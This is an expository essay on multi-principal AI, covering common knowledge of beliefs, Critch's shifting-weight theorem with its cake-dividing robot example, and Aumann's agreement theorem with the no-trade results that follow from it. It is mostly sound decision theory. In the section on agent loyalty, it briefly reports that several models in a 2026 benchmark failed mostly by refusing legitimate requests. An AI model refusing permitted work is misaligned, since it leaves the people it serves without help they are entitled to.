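# Common knowledge of beliefs among parties who jointly direct an AI

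## Several parties, one AI, and what they know of each other's beliefs

An AI system can act for several parties at once. A couple may own a household robot, a team may share an office assistant, and two companies or two states may jointly commission a system. The parties usually want different things. They may also hold different beliefs about how the world works, so the system's designer must decide what to assume about those beliefs. Some formal designs assume that each party's beliefs are *common knowledge* among all of them, which is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing what everyone thinks. These designs also assume that no party would change its mind on learning what the others believe. Game theorists have studied common knowledge since the 1970s, mostly without considering AI, and their results help in judging how realistic these assumptions are.

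Suppose two companies commission one AI to defend both their networks, a use that *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proposed for jointly owned systems. Each company would like the AI to protect its own data first. They could settle this conflict of aims by negotiating how much weight each company's interests get. But they also disagree about a fact. The first company thinks there is a 70% chance that the next serious attack will come through stolen passwords. The second puts the chance at 20% and expects attackers to get in through unpatched software. The AI can't guard everything equally, so this disagreement affects what it should do. Negotiating over it is also odder than negotiating over aims, because the disagreement might go away. Perhaps the second company has seen a flaw in the software that the first has never heard of. If so, the first company would want a different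 policy as soon as it found out, and might regret the one it had signed.

### Principals, priors and posteriors

A *principal* is a person, company or state on whose behalf an AI acts. A couple who give orders to the same household robot are two principals. Ordinary deployed systems already have more than one principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, applies the term both to businesses that build products on Claude and to the people who use those products.

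Serving several principals is hard even when nobody disagrees about facts. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models with several users at once and found that leading models often failed to apply stable priorities when the users' objectives conflicted. In their formal model, the AI maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities (numbers that measure how good an outcome is for each user), subject to rules about authority and privacy. Each user has private information, but the formal model doesn't give users separate probabilities about how the world works.

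A *prior* is the probability a party holds before taking a piece of information into account, and a *posterior* is the probability it holds afterwards. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out treating every possible bias as equally likely, so each gives the next toss a prior probability of 1/2 of landing heads. From this prior, someone who has seen h heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Each person then tosses the coin once in private. The first sees heads and moves to 2/3, and the second sees tails and moves to 1/3. If they now tell each other their posteriors, each can work out what the other saw, and both end at 1/2.

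The two coin-tossers have a *common prior*, meaning that both start from the same probability distribution, so any later difference between their beliefs comes only from what each has seen. A friend who assumed from the start that the coin came from a joke shop would not share that prior, and could still disagree with them after watching the same tosses.

What a party has seen also needs a formal description, and the usual one is an *information partition*, a division of the possible states of the world into groups that the party cannot tell apart. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, give the example of two firms, each of which is either profitable or losing money. That makes four possible states. Each firm sees only its own accounts, so the first firm can tell the two states in which it is profitable from the two in which it is losing, and can't see any further into either pair.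 The second firm's partition cuts the same four states the other way. A party's posterior for an event follows from its prior and its partition:

posterior = (prior probability that the event occurs and the state lies in the party's group) ÷ (prior probability of the whole group)

If all four states are equally likely, then a profitable first firm gives a probability of 1/2 to its rival being profitable too.

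### Everyone knowing, and common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference between mutual and common knowledge with a small example. Every student in a class arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. The fact is then *mutual knowledge*, which requires only that everyone know it. Then one student tells the whole class that the instructor told her so. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor, but the fact is now *common knowledge*, which means that every student knows it, knows that every student knows it, and so on without end.

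A four-state example of Aumann's suggests that the upper levels of the stack matter. The states, numbered 1 to 4, are equally likely, and the event occurs in states 1 and 4. The first party can tell only whether the state is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. The second party can tell only whether the state is 4.

| State | Does the event occur? | First party's posterior | Second party's posterior |
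|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | yes | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is 1. The first party says 1/2, the second says 1/3, and each knows the other's figure, because the first party's figure is 1/2 in every state and the second party's is 1/3 in both of the states that the first considers possible. But the second party doesn't know that the first knows the second party's figure. The second party can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 the first party would be unable to tell 3 from 4, so it wouldn't know whether the second party's figure was 1/3 or 1.

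Aumann's formal definition replaces the endless chain of "she knows that he knows" with a finite check. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state reachable from the true state by a series of steps, each to a state that one of the parties can't distinguish from the last. State 1 leads through state 3 to state 4. In state 4 the second party's posterior is 1, so its posterior of 1/3 in state 1 is not common knowledge.

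The two parties now state their figures aloud. When the second party announces 1/3, both can rule out state 4, and each can see the other do so. If the state were 3, the first party would now know that and would drop to 0. Instead it announces 1/2 again, so the second party can also rule out state 3 and moves from 1/3 to 1/2. The second party changed its estimate even though each already knew the other's figure before anyone spoke. For the two companies, learning each other's estimates from leaked memos is therefore a poor substitute for an open exchange.

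### The assumption as Critch stated it

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) wanted to make it easier for two parties, the principals, to bargain over a shared machine, and so less tempting to build rival ones. He looked for policies (rules for what the machine does after each possible series of observations) that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs. Before stating his theorem about such policies, he assumes that the principals have common knowledge of the policy they choose, which looks mild, since they can read the contract in the same room. He also assumes that they have "common knowledge of one another's posterior".

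Critch calls the assumption of common knowledge of posteriors critical because parties reveal information as they bargain, so one should expect their beliefs to shift in response to one another's behaviour. The assumption implies that this shifting has finished. Critch describes the result as an equilibrium in which each party has already taken the other's view into account and has no wish to revise its beliefs again.

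The theorem's algebra works for any pair of beliefs. The assumption ensures that the principals will still hold these beliefs when they sign. If the first company's 70% would fall to 40% once it learned what the second company has seen, then a policy that is optimal given the 70% serves a belief that the company would drop after one conversation with the second.

Critch loosens this requirement in a footnote, where he writes that it would be enough for the players to have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the machine cannot in some way mediate. He adds that future work should design ways of helping parties to attain common knowledge, "or to obviate the need to assume it". The looser requirement seems much weaker, since a disagreement can persist because both sides are stubborn or because neither will disclose its evidence, even if their beliefs never become common knowledge.

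Among the limitations he lists near the end of the paper, Critch says the assumption is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has made observations she has not, because she will then see his beliefs as containing information she could use. He words the assumption more strongly there than before, saying that the players have common knowledge of each other's priors *and observations*. That is different from common knowledge of posteriors. In Aumann's coin example, a posterior of 2/3 can come from a single toss that landed heads or from four tosses with three heads and a tail, and someone who hears only "2/3" can't tell which.

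Six months later, Critch and Russell assumed common knowledge of the beliefs that the principals hold when they create the AI, but called these beliefs priors where Critch had called them posteriors. Both names fit the same beliefs, which take into account everything the principals learned up to the signing but nothing the AI will observe after it. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) uses the phrase "common knowledge assumption" only for the policy, and its main text omits both the sentence about beliefs and its footnote. The omission may matter, because the paper's leading example still depends on that sentence. In the example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, they disagree about what colour its sensors will register, and they have common knowledge of all these facts, including their disagreement.

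In a review that the machine-learning conference NIPS published alongside *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Reviewer 2 objected that the mechanism assumes knowledge of the players' beliefs, which players may be unwilling to reveal or unable to state precisely enough. The objection is about the machine's information, so it doesn't directly address Critch's assumption about what the parties know of each other's beliefs. But a principal who won't tell the machine her beliefs has probably not made them common knowledge among the parties either.

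### Agreement, settled disagreement, moving beliefs

Critch and Russell want future work to help principals share information until they reach "either a state of agreement or a persistent disagreement". The parties to a shared AI can therefore be in any of three conditions: agreement, persistent disagreement, or the stage before they reach either.

In *agreement*, the parties hold the same probabilities. The two companies have compared notes, both now put the probability at 45%, and they disagree only about whose data comes first.

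In *settled disagreement*, the parties' different beliefs are common knowledge, and knowing them would not lead any party to revise its own. The first company still says 70% and the second still says 20%, though each has heard the other out and knows that the other has listened. Critch's assumption describes this condition whenever the principals' beliefs differ.

*Moving beliefs* are beliefs that would still change if a party learned what the others believe, know or are willing to sign. For example, suppose the second company readily accepts a clause under which it loses heavily if the next attack comes through stolen passwords. The first company then learns how confident the second is, and may lower its own estimate from 70%. Lehrer and Samet describe the same effect in betting, where players give each other information by showing that they are willing to bet, and both then reassess the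 odds.

If a designer asks each principal for a probability only once, the answers do not show whether their beliefs are still changing or they have settled into disagreement. On the day of signing, the two companies may report 70% and 20% in either case. The cases differ in what the companies would report after another week of talking.

Critch's design rests on the view that the parties' disagreement will be stable, at least by the time they sign. Those who reason from Aumann's theorem, by which people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of differing posteriors, expect honest parties to end up agreeing. Those who doubt that the parties' beliefs ever become common knowledge expect those beliefs to keep changing even after the AI starts work.

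## The case for designing around settled disagreement

The case starts with a warning from Critch and Russell that two nations unable to agree on what a shared AI should do could fall into an arms race, which would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. On this view, the parties can reach a deal without first resolving their disagreements about facts. A contract can take each party's beliefs as they stand and offer both parties more, by their own estimates, than a contract that ignores the difference in beliefs.

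### Harsanyi's fixed weights

The economist John Harsanyi proved the theorem that most work on this problem starts from, in 1955. Suppose that the principals share one set of probabilities for what each policy would lead to. Then, as Desai and colleagues summarise the theorem, a Pareto optimal policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of the principals' utilities:

w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂

Under these conditions the principals only have to negotiate the weights. In a 2020 interview for the podcast AXRP, Critch told Daniel Filan that shared belief is a key assumption of the theorem and usually goes unstated. His cake example shows what happens when the principals' beliefs differ.

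Alice and Bob own a robot that will look at a cake and then divide it. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot will see a red cake and a 10% chance that it will see a green one. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the cake's colour.

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, with weight r on Alice's and 1 − r on Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and halving it scores 20 whatever r is. So whatever colour the cake is, the robot halves it if r lies between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Bob if r is lower, and gives it all to Alice if r is higher.

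Alice and Bob can do better by betting on the colour. Under the bet, the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it sees red and gives Bob the whole cake if it sees green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob, whereas halving the cake gives each of them 20. The main possibilities are these:

| What the robot does | Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs | Bob's expected utility, by his beliefs |
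|---|---|---|
| Always gives the cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Red: all to Alice. Green: halves it | 29 | 18 |
| Red: all to Alice. Green: all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Always halves it | 20 | 20 |
| Red: halves it. Green: all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| Always gives the cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Critch proves that no fixed r can produce the bet. Two of the robot's options tie only when r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, so only then could it let the colour decide between them. Even then, either Alice or Bob expects 20 or less.

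The gain from betting depends entirely on the difference in beliefs. If Bob also thought red was 90% likely, he would value his side of the bet at 3 and refuse it. Halving would then be the sensible compromise, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would be enough.

### Why the weights have to move

To generalise from the cake, Critch describes each principal's outlook as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a standard model of an agent that acts in a series of steps and has only indirect evidence about the state of the world. An outlook includes:

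- the states that the world might be in
- the probability of each change of state after each action
- the probability of each observation in each state
- a utility for every possible sequence of states

Two principals may differ on everything in this list. Their outlooks must share only the machine's available actions, its possible observations and the number of steps, so that the same policy can run in both.

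The proof can be drawn as a graph. Plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility by her own beliefs on one axis and Bob's by his on the other. The machine may also pick between two policies at random before it starts, so every point on the line between them is available too. The available points therefore fill a convex shape, meaning one without dents, and the Pareto optimal policies lie on its outer edge. At any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of this line corresponds to a pair of weights for which the policy maximises

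w₁ × (Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility, by his beliefs)

This looks like Harsanyi's sum, but the two expectations use different probabilities, and both are calculated for the whole policy before the machine has observed anything.

Critch then combines the two outlooks into one by imagining a weighted coin that lands on Alice's side with probability w₁ and on Bob's side with probability w₂. Whichever side comes up, the world works as that person believes, and the machine's task is to maximise that person's utility. The machine never sees how the coin lands, and its expected utility in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum above. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if, for some weighting of the coin, it is the best policy for a single agent facing this problem.

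Such an agent can learn about the coin from what it observes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on Alice's side is proportional to w₁ times the probability that Alice's outlook gave to the observations so far. At each step, the best action is therefore the one that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(U₂)

P₁(observations) is the probability Alice gave to everything the machine has observed, taking its past actions as given. E₁(U₁) is the utility she would now expect from the action under consideration. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for Bob. If the two share all their beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

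A principal who predicts well gains more say over the machine's goals because the coin selects a whole outlook, beliefs and utility together. Evidence that the world works as Alice thought is therefore also evidence that the machine should be serving Alice. Critch calls the coin a fiction and acknowledges that many would consider it a "type error" to mix facts and values like this. But Alice and Bob don't have to believe in the coin. Each accepts the shifting weights because each expects to gain more than they lose.

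### How fast control shifts

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. A red observation multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 9 to 1. If both regard successive observations as independent, the ratio becomes 81 to 1 after a second red observation and 729 to 1 after a third. Each green observation divides the ratio by nine.

These ratios have large effects if the robot has a new cake to divide every day. The robot gives Alice the whole cake whenever her weight is more than twice Bob's. After one red cake, Bob can get at most half of the next one, because a green cake would only bring the ratio back to 1 to 1. After two red cakes, he gets none of the third, even if it is green.

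The starting weights that the parties bargain over can matter much less than this. With a single cake, the robot carries out the same bet whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11 (roughly 18% and 82%).

Milder disagreements also shift control. The two companies assign probabilities of 70% and 20% to an attack through stolen passwords. Their weights start equal, and one such attack would make them 3.5 to 1 in the first company's favour. If both companies regard the attacks as independent, four in a row would make the weights about 150 to 1, and the second company would have almost no say in whose data the system protects first.

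A principal's weight falls more slowly if their beliefs leave room for learning. If Bob allows that he may be wrong about the bakery, he will give the second red cake a higher probability than he gave the first, and his weight will fall by less. The weight of a principal who is certain and wrong falls to zero at once.

Desai and colleagues saw both a gradual shift and a sudden one when they tested the theorem on a simulated robot in a grid. One principal wanted the robot to reach Goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach Goal 2 and believed that each move fails 20% of the time. When moves always succeeded, the robot headed for Goal 2 at first, then turned towards Goal 1 after eight moves. By the theorem, those eight successes would have cut the second principal's weight, relative to the first's, to 0.8⁸, or about 17% of its starting value. When moves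 could fail, the robot's first move failed. The first principal had given failure a probability of zero, so that principal's weight fell to zero, and no later observation could have restored it.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each stage, because a principal who sees no future benefit may be tempted to stop cooperating. In the run where moves always succeeded, the second principal would have kept expecting a good result until the robot turned away from Goal 2, when the expected reward fell sharply. The theorem assumes that the principals can't stop cooperating, since they choose a policy once and the machine then follows it to the end.

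### What the proof needs, and what the parties need

The proof doesn't depend on Alice and Bob knowing anything about each other's beliefs. Drawing the convex shape requires only their two outlooks and a list of possible policies, the coin requires the same two outlooks and a pair of weights, and the rest follows from Bayes' rule. Alice and Bob could each give the machine's designer a sealed description of their outlook and never learn the other's, and the resulting policy would still be Pareto optimal for the two outlooks described.

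Critch's assumption of common knowledge guarantees only that, after seeing the whole deal, Alice and Bob would not want to change what they put in the envelopes.

This separation helps Critch's case, because evidence that common knowledge is rare casts doubt on whether the theorem's inputs are stable, but not on the theorem itself. There may be other ways to get stable inputs. His footnote offers one, since it requires only a "persistent disagreement" that the machine can't in some way mediate. He later doubted that people often reach common knowledge of a disagreement at all, so his case depends heavily on this weaker condition.

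I think the best defence of the weaker condition is that a designer needs to know whether the parties' beliefs will stay the same, not why. Suppose one state bases its estimate on intelligence it will never declassify, and the other state knows this and has already allowed for it. Or suppose two companies' security teams have read the same reports and still disagree after months of meetings. Neither pair needs common knowledge, with its endless chain of "she knows that he knows", for their disagreement to be settled. If no available conversation would change their estimates, waiting for them to agree only delays the deal.

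The condition also allows Alice and Bob to keep learning from whatever the robot observes, because each principal's expected utility in the theorem takes those observations into account. The condition excludes only changes of mind that come from learning about each other.

However, it is hard to tell in advance that an AI can't mediate a disagreement. In the multi-user systems that Yang and colleagues describe, the shared agent may see more than any one user does, and it must decide what it may use and what it may disclose to whom. An AI with access to both companies' files might therefore have information that explains their disagreement, but be unable to share it only because of the access rules the companies chose. The disagreement would persist, but the companies could end it by changing the rules.

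### What the bet buys and who pays for it

Critch argues for Pareto optimality on the grounds that it makes a deal more likely. As he explained to Filan, each party compares a proposed plan with its best alternative if negotiations fail, and a mediator may not know how good that alternative is. If the plan could be better for one party without being worse for the other, that party may needlessly reject it. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get 25 by buying their own robot. They would both reject a shared robot that splits the cake in half, but accept one that carries out the bet.

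But Alice and Bob can't both be right about the colour. Whichever colour the robot sees, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Anyone with a single set of probabilities would expect their utilities to total 30 under the bet, compared with 40 if the robot always halved the cake. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, which is a gain only by their own beliefs at the time of signing.

Critch told Filan that he regards the theorem as descriptive and does not recommend building systems this way, because "a lot of bad outcomes" can follow from the dynamics it describes. He gave the example of a guest who agrees to record a podcast without knowing, as the host does, that the recording service has poor privacy. The guest agrees because of a false belief and is worse off afterwards. With a long-running AI, the party with worse information would lose a bet of this sort at every step,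 and its influence would keep falling. Critch saw a trade-off between cooperation and fairness and said he didn't yet know how to balance the two.

Filan replied that people already live with institutions that reward the better informed, such as the stock market. Critch answered that the market concentrates resources among those who predict it best, and cited the Occupy Wall Street protests as evidence that many people object. Filan also noted that someone who knows little about individual companies can buy an index fund. The principals of a shared AI have a similar protection only if they write one into the contract, such as a minimum weight for each of them. By the theorem, this would generally reduce their expected gain from betting.

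People may want that protection. Reviewer 2 of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality, because people often seem to prefer a fair deal to one that is Pareto optimal but favours the other side.

The shifting weights don't always give each principal a reason to supply an accurate model. Reviewer 3 thought they seemed to, and saw this as an advantage because it would remove the problem of cheating, but the cake example shows otherwise. Suppose the weights start equal, Bob reports his beliefs honestly, and Alice falsely reports that she gives each colour 50%. She still gets the whole cake if it is red. If it is green, the ratio of her weight to Bob's is now 5 to 9, which gives her just over a third of the total, so the robot halves the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 29, up from 27. Bob expects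 18, which is less than he would get if the robot always halved the cake. Critch lists incentives to misreport beliefs among the problems his framework leaves open.

### Whether later designs model beliefs

According to Critch, individual researchers had taken an interest in the work by 2020, but no group had built on it. Most later research on AI systems with several principals has modeled what the principals want but not how their beliefs about the world differ.

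The omission is clearest in two papers on *multi-principal assistance games*, in which a robot tries to help several people without knowing at first what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, gives each person a private reward function but places everyone in one "world model", with a single set of probabilities for what follows from each action. Critch joined the group for a second paper with a similar title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), which also uses one set of probabilities for everybody.

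Both papers deal with people who misrepresent their preferences to get the robot to favour their own side. The second proposes learning from work whose results matter to the people doing it, so that they lose something by pretending. In one simple voting model, this cuts the share of cases open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. Neither paper offers an equivalent for beliefs, and a robot built on their model could mistake a belief for a preference. If the first company puts most of its effort into password security, the robot may infer that the company cares most about whatever the passwords protect, when it just expects the next attack to target passwords.

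Researchers who apply social choice theory (the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision) to AI alignment work with even less information about beliefs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the methods it surveys take only one input, the share of people who prefer one response to another. Standard training methods treat conflicting preferences as noise around a shared judgement, whereas the social choice approach allows that people's values really differ. But two people who share values may still prefer different medical advice because they disagree about whether a drug works, and the data would look the same as if their values differed.

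Other papers have a similar focus. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recounts the argument that disagreement is irreducible. This resembles Critch's starting point, except that the disagreement is about preferences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests treating the choice of an AI's constitution as an election with several winners in which the candidates are values.

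*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) comes closer, because its three sources of misalignment include information and the variety of principals. But the first mainly concerns how well people can observe and verify the AI system, and the second concerns conflicts between people's values and interests, so a disagreement about facts between two principals doesn't fit neatly under either.

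The 2026 papers on agent loyalty study a different arrangement, in which an AI represents one principal in dealings with an outsider. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the agent a briefing of private facts, limits and instructions, such as the lowest price a seller would accept for a car, and test whether it protects them under pressure. The briefing contains no probabilities about how the world works. Nine of the 13 models failed in at most 19.5% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing legitimate requests.

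*Loyal Agents* (2026) likewise defines loyalty in terms of information, as preventing leaks that an opponent could exploit and resisting manipulative information from outside. Such loyalty could help prolong a disagreement. If the two companies negotiated through such agents, each agent might withhold the evidence that would change the other company's mind.

Economists have done more to include beliefs. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reviews extensions of Harsanyi's work to people with different priors, including rules that form a collective prior by *linear pooling*, a weighted average of the individuals' priors. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers two people, Ann and Bob, who would get the same utility from a reform in each state of the world but disagree about how likely the states are. To respect what they agree on, the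 paper's rules include suitable combinations of their priors in the set that society uses.

If the robot instead pooled their beliefs, averaging Alice's 90% and Bob's 10% to get 50%, and weighted their utilities equally, it would halve the cake whatever its colour. Alice and Bob would each give up a bet that they value at 27, but would avoid the risk of getting nothing.

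## The case that honest reasoners cannot stay in known disagreement

The robot can bet on Alice's 90% and Bob's 10%, or average them to 50%. Either way, it treats the two figures as fixed, but there is a well-known argument that they shouldn't be. If Alice learns that Bob is confident the cake will be green, she should wonder what he has seen, and Bob should wonder the same about her.

### Aumann's theorem and its proof

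If two people have a common prior, and it is common knowledge what probability each of them now gives to some event, then those two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different things. Aumann published this theorem "with some diffidence", because he thought the mathematics trivial once one has the right framework. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall that when they came across Aumann's paper as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe the result.

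The proof uses a fact about averages. For example, a school might sort its pupils into classes and, separately, into sports teams. If girls make up 60% of every class, they make up 60% of the school. If they also make up the same share of every team, that share must be 60% too, because it also equals the share for the whole school.

In the theorem, the pupils are possible states of the world and the girls are the states in which the event occurs. The classes are the *cells* (groups) of the first party's information partition, and the teams are the cells of the second party's. The proof then goes as follows:

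1. Let P be the set of all states reachable, in Aumann's sense, from the true state. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout P.
2. P consists of whole cells of the first party's partition, because if it contains one state it also contains every state that the first party can't tell apart from that one.
3. The first party's posterior, q₁, is common knowledge, so it is the same in all of these cells. In each cell, the states where the event occurs therefore have a fraction q₁ of the cell's probability.
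4. Adding up the cells gives: probability of (event and P) = q₁ × probability of P.
5. P also consists of whole cells of the second party's partition, so the same addition gives: probability of (event and P) = q₂ × probability of P. Hence q₁ = q₂.

In the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Liang (2022) points out that the proof extends directly to any finite number of parties.

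Aumann's four-state example shows where the proof breaks down if the posteriors are not common knowledge. All four states are reachable, and the event occurs in half of them. The first party's posterior is 1/2 in both of its cells. The second party's is 1/3 in a cell of three states and 1 in a cell of one state, which averages to (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 1/2. Because the second party's posteriors vary between cells, its posterior can be 1/3 while the first party's is 1/2.

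The common prior matters in the last two steps, where both parties weigh the states with the same probabilities, but they only need to agree on how likely the event is given P. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) gives an extreme example with four states, a to d. One party starts out certain that the state is a or b, and the other is certain that it is c or d. Yet if both learn that the state is a or b, each gives a probability of 1/2 to a. They agree because the second party already had a view about what to think if it turned out to be wrong, and this view happened to match the first party's.

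### How conversation leads to agreement

Aumann's theorem applies to people whose posteriors are already common knowledge, but it doesn't describe how they become common knowledge. One announcement each may not be enough. Aumann considers two people who have each tossed the same coin four times, one getting three heads and the other getting one, without knowing how many tosses the other was allowed. They announce probabilities of heads of 2/3 and 1/3. Each should revise, but each may put more weight on their own tosses, so their new figures may still differ. Aumann expected the figures to end up equal if the two people kept exchanging them, and Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that this happens whenever the number of possible states is finite.

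Their procedure is now called the *standard protocol*. The parties take turns announcing their current estimate. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different estimate.

Liang works through an example with nine equally likely states and two people, Bob and Carly, who want to know whether the state is 3 or 4. Bob can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Carly can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Both know what the other can and can't tell apart. The true state is 1. In Liang's version they announce their figures at the same time, but if they take turns the conversation goes like this:

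| Turn | Announcement | States it rules out | What the listener learns about the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where Bob would have said 0 | Nothing, since Carly knew it was one of 1 to 4 |
| 2 | Carly: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where Carly would have said 0 | Nothing, since Bob knew it was one of 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Bob: 1/3 | 4, where Bob would now have said 1 | Carly learns that it is one of 1 to 3 |
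| 4 | Carly: 1/3 | None | Nothing |

Carly can't tell from Bob's first announcement whether he has seen {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, because he would have said 1/3 in either case. She then says 1/2. If Bob had seen {4, 5, 6}, he could have used her answer to rule out 5 and 6, and he would have been certain of 4. So when he repeats 1/3 on the third turn, Carly can infer that he saw {1, 2, 3}, and she lowers her probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

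The first two turns reduce the number of states consistent with common knowledge from nine to six and then to four, even though neither person's estimate changes. Without those turns, Carly would have learned nothing when Bob gave 1/3 a second time.

Such a conversation must end. Any announcement that could teach the listener something splits at least one of the listener's cells into smaller ones. The cells never merge again, because the parties don't forget what they have heard. With finitely many states, there can be only finitely many splits. After the last one, each party can predict what the other will announce, so both estimates are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. The section "How much conversation it takes to agree" covers how many turns this takes.

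The argument works only if the parties' private information stays fixed while they talk. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, warns that the process can fail to converge if they get new private information between announcements. The principals of a long-running AI would usually keep getting such information.

The parties in these examples are not haggling. An online review of the 1982 paper, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, makes this clear with a coin that is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails. Somebody will flip it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so each thinks there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads. If they were bargaining they would have nothing to discuss. But when Abigail announces 90%, Benjamin learns that she saw heads too, quite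 possibly on the other flip, and he moves to about 94%. She can work this out and joins him there. In the nine-state example, Carly moves all the way to Bob's figure and he doesn't move at all. (Parties can also agree without learning anything from each other, as "Whether parties who agree have pooled what they know" explains.)

### Why a willing opponent is bad news

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied Aumann's idea to trading. Suppose some traders have an arrangement that is already Pareto optimal by their prior beliefs. Then each of them receives private news. Their beliefs now differ, so one might expect them to want to bet against each other. Milgrom and Stokey proved that they won't, under these conditions:

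- no trader enjoys risk for its own sake
- the traders agree on how likely each piece of news would be in each state that affects their payoffs (such beliefs are *concordant*, and a common prior guarantees them)
- when a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it.

Under these conditions, any trade that everyone accepts leaves all of them indifferent. If they strictly dislike risk, they don't trade at all. The proof is by contradiction. If there were a trade that some of them would gladly make and nobody would object to, they could have agreed before the news arrived to make it whenever the occasion arose. That plan would have improved on their original arrangement, which is impossible because the original arrangement was Pareto optimal.

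The intuition is that people with a Pareto optimal arrangement have no need to insure each other, so they would trade only in the hope of a favourable bet. With a common prior, the other side's willingness to take that bet is evidence against taking it. Milgrom and Stokey mention that the economist Milton Harris named this result after Groucho Marx, who said he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

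Milgrom and Stokey's example shows how much reasoning this takes. Put in terms of a harvest, Trader 1 wins a dollar from Trader 2 if the harvest is good and pays a dollar if it is poor. There are five possible crop reports, and the traders share these prior probabilities:

| Report | Good harvest | Poor harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

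Trader 1 can tell only whether the report is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and Trader 2 only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. The actual report is 3, which means the harvest is equally likely to be good or poor. But Trader 1, knowing only that the report is 3 or 4, thinks there is a 2/3 chance of a good harvest. Trader 2, knowing only that it is 2 or 3, thinks there is a 2/3 chance of a poor one. If they go by these figures alone, both accept the bet.

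They also accept if each thinks one step ahead. Trader 1 can calculate that Trader 2 would expect to gain from the bet whether the report is 3 or 4, so Trader 1 seems to learn nothing from Trader 2's acceptance.

The bet fails only when they reason further. If the report were 1, Trader 2 would know it and refuse. So if Trader 1 had seen "1 or 2" and Trader 2 accepted, the report would have to be 2, which makes a poor harvest three times as likely as a good one. Trader 1 should therefore refuse after seeing "1 or 2". By the same reasoning from the other end, Trader 2 should refuse after seeing "4 or 5". Trader 1, who has actually seen "3 or 4", can infer that if Trader 2 accepts, the report is 3. The bet is then worth nothing, and anyone who even slightly dislikes risk will decline it.

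If the two companies share a prior, the first gets this kind of information when the second readily accepts the clause about stolen passwords.

The theorem doesn't rule out Alice and Bob's bet on the cake, however. It assumes that the starting arrangement is Pareto optimal by the parties' own priors. If their priors about the colour differ, always halving the cake isn't Pareto optimal, because both can expect to gain by betting. Once they have signed the bet, later private hints about the colour give them no reason to renegotiate, provided they agree on how likely each hint would be for a red cake and for a green one. If they had shared a prior about the colour from the start, halving would already have been Pareto optimal, and no private hints would have led them to sign the bet.

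### What a speaker should expect in reply

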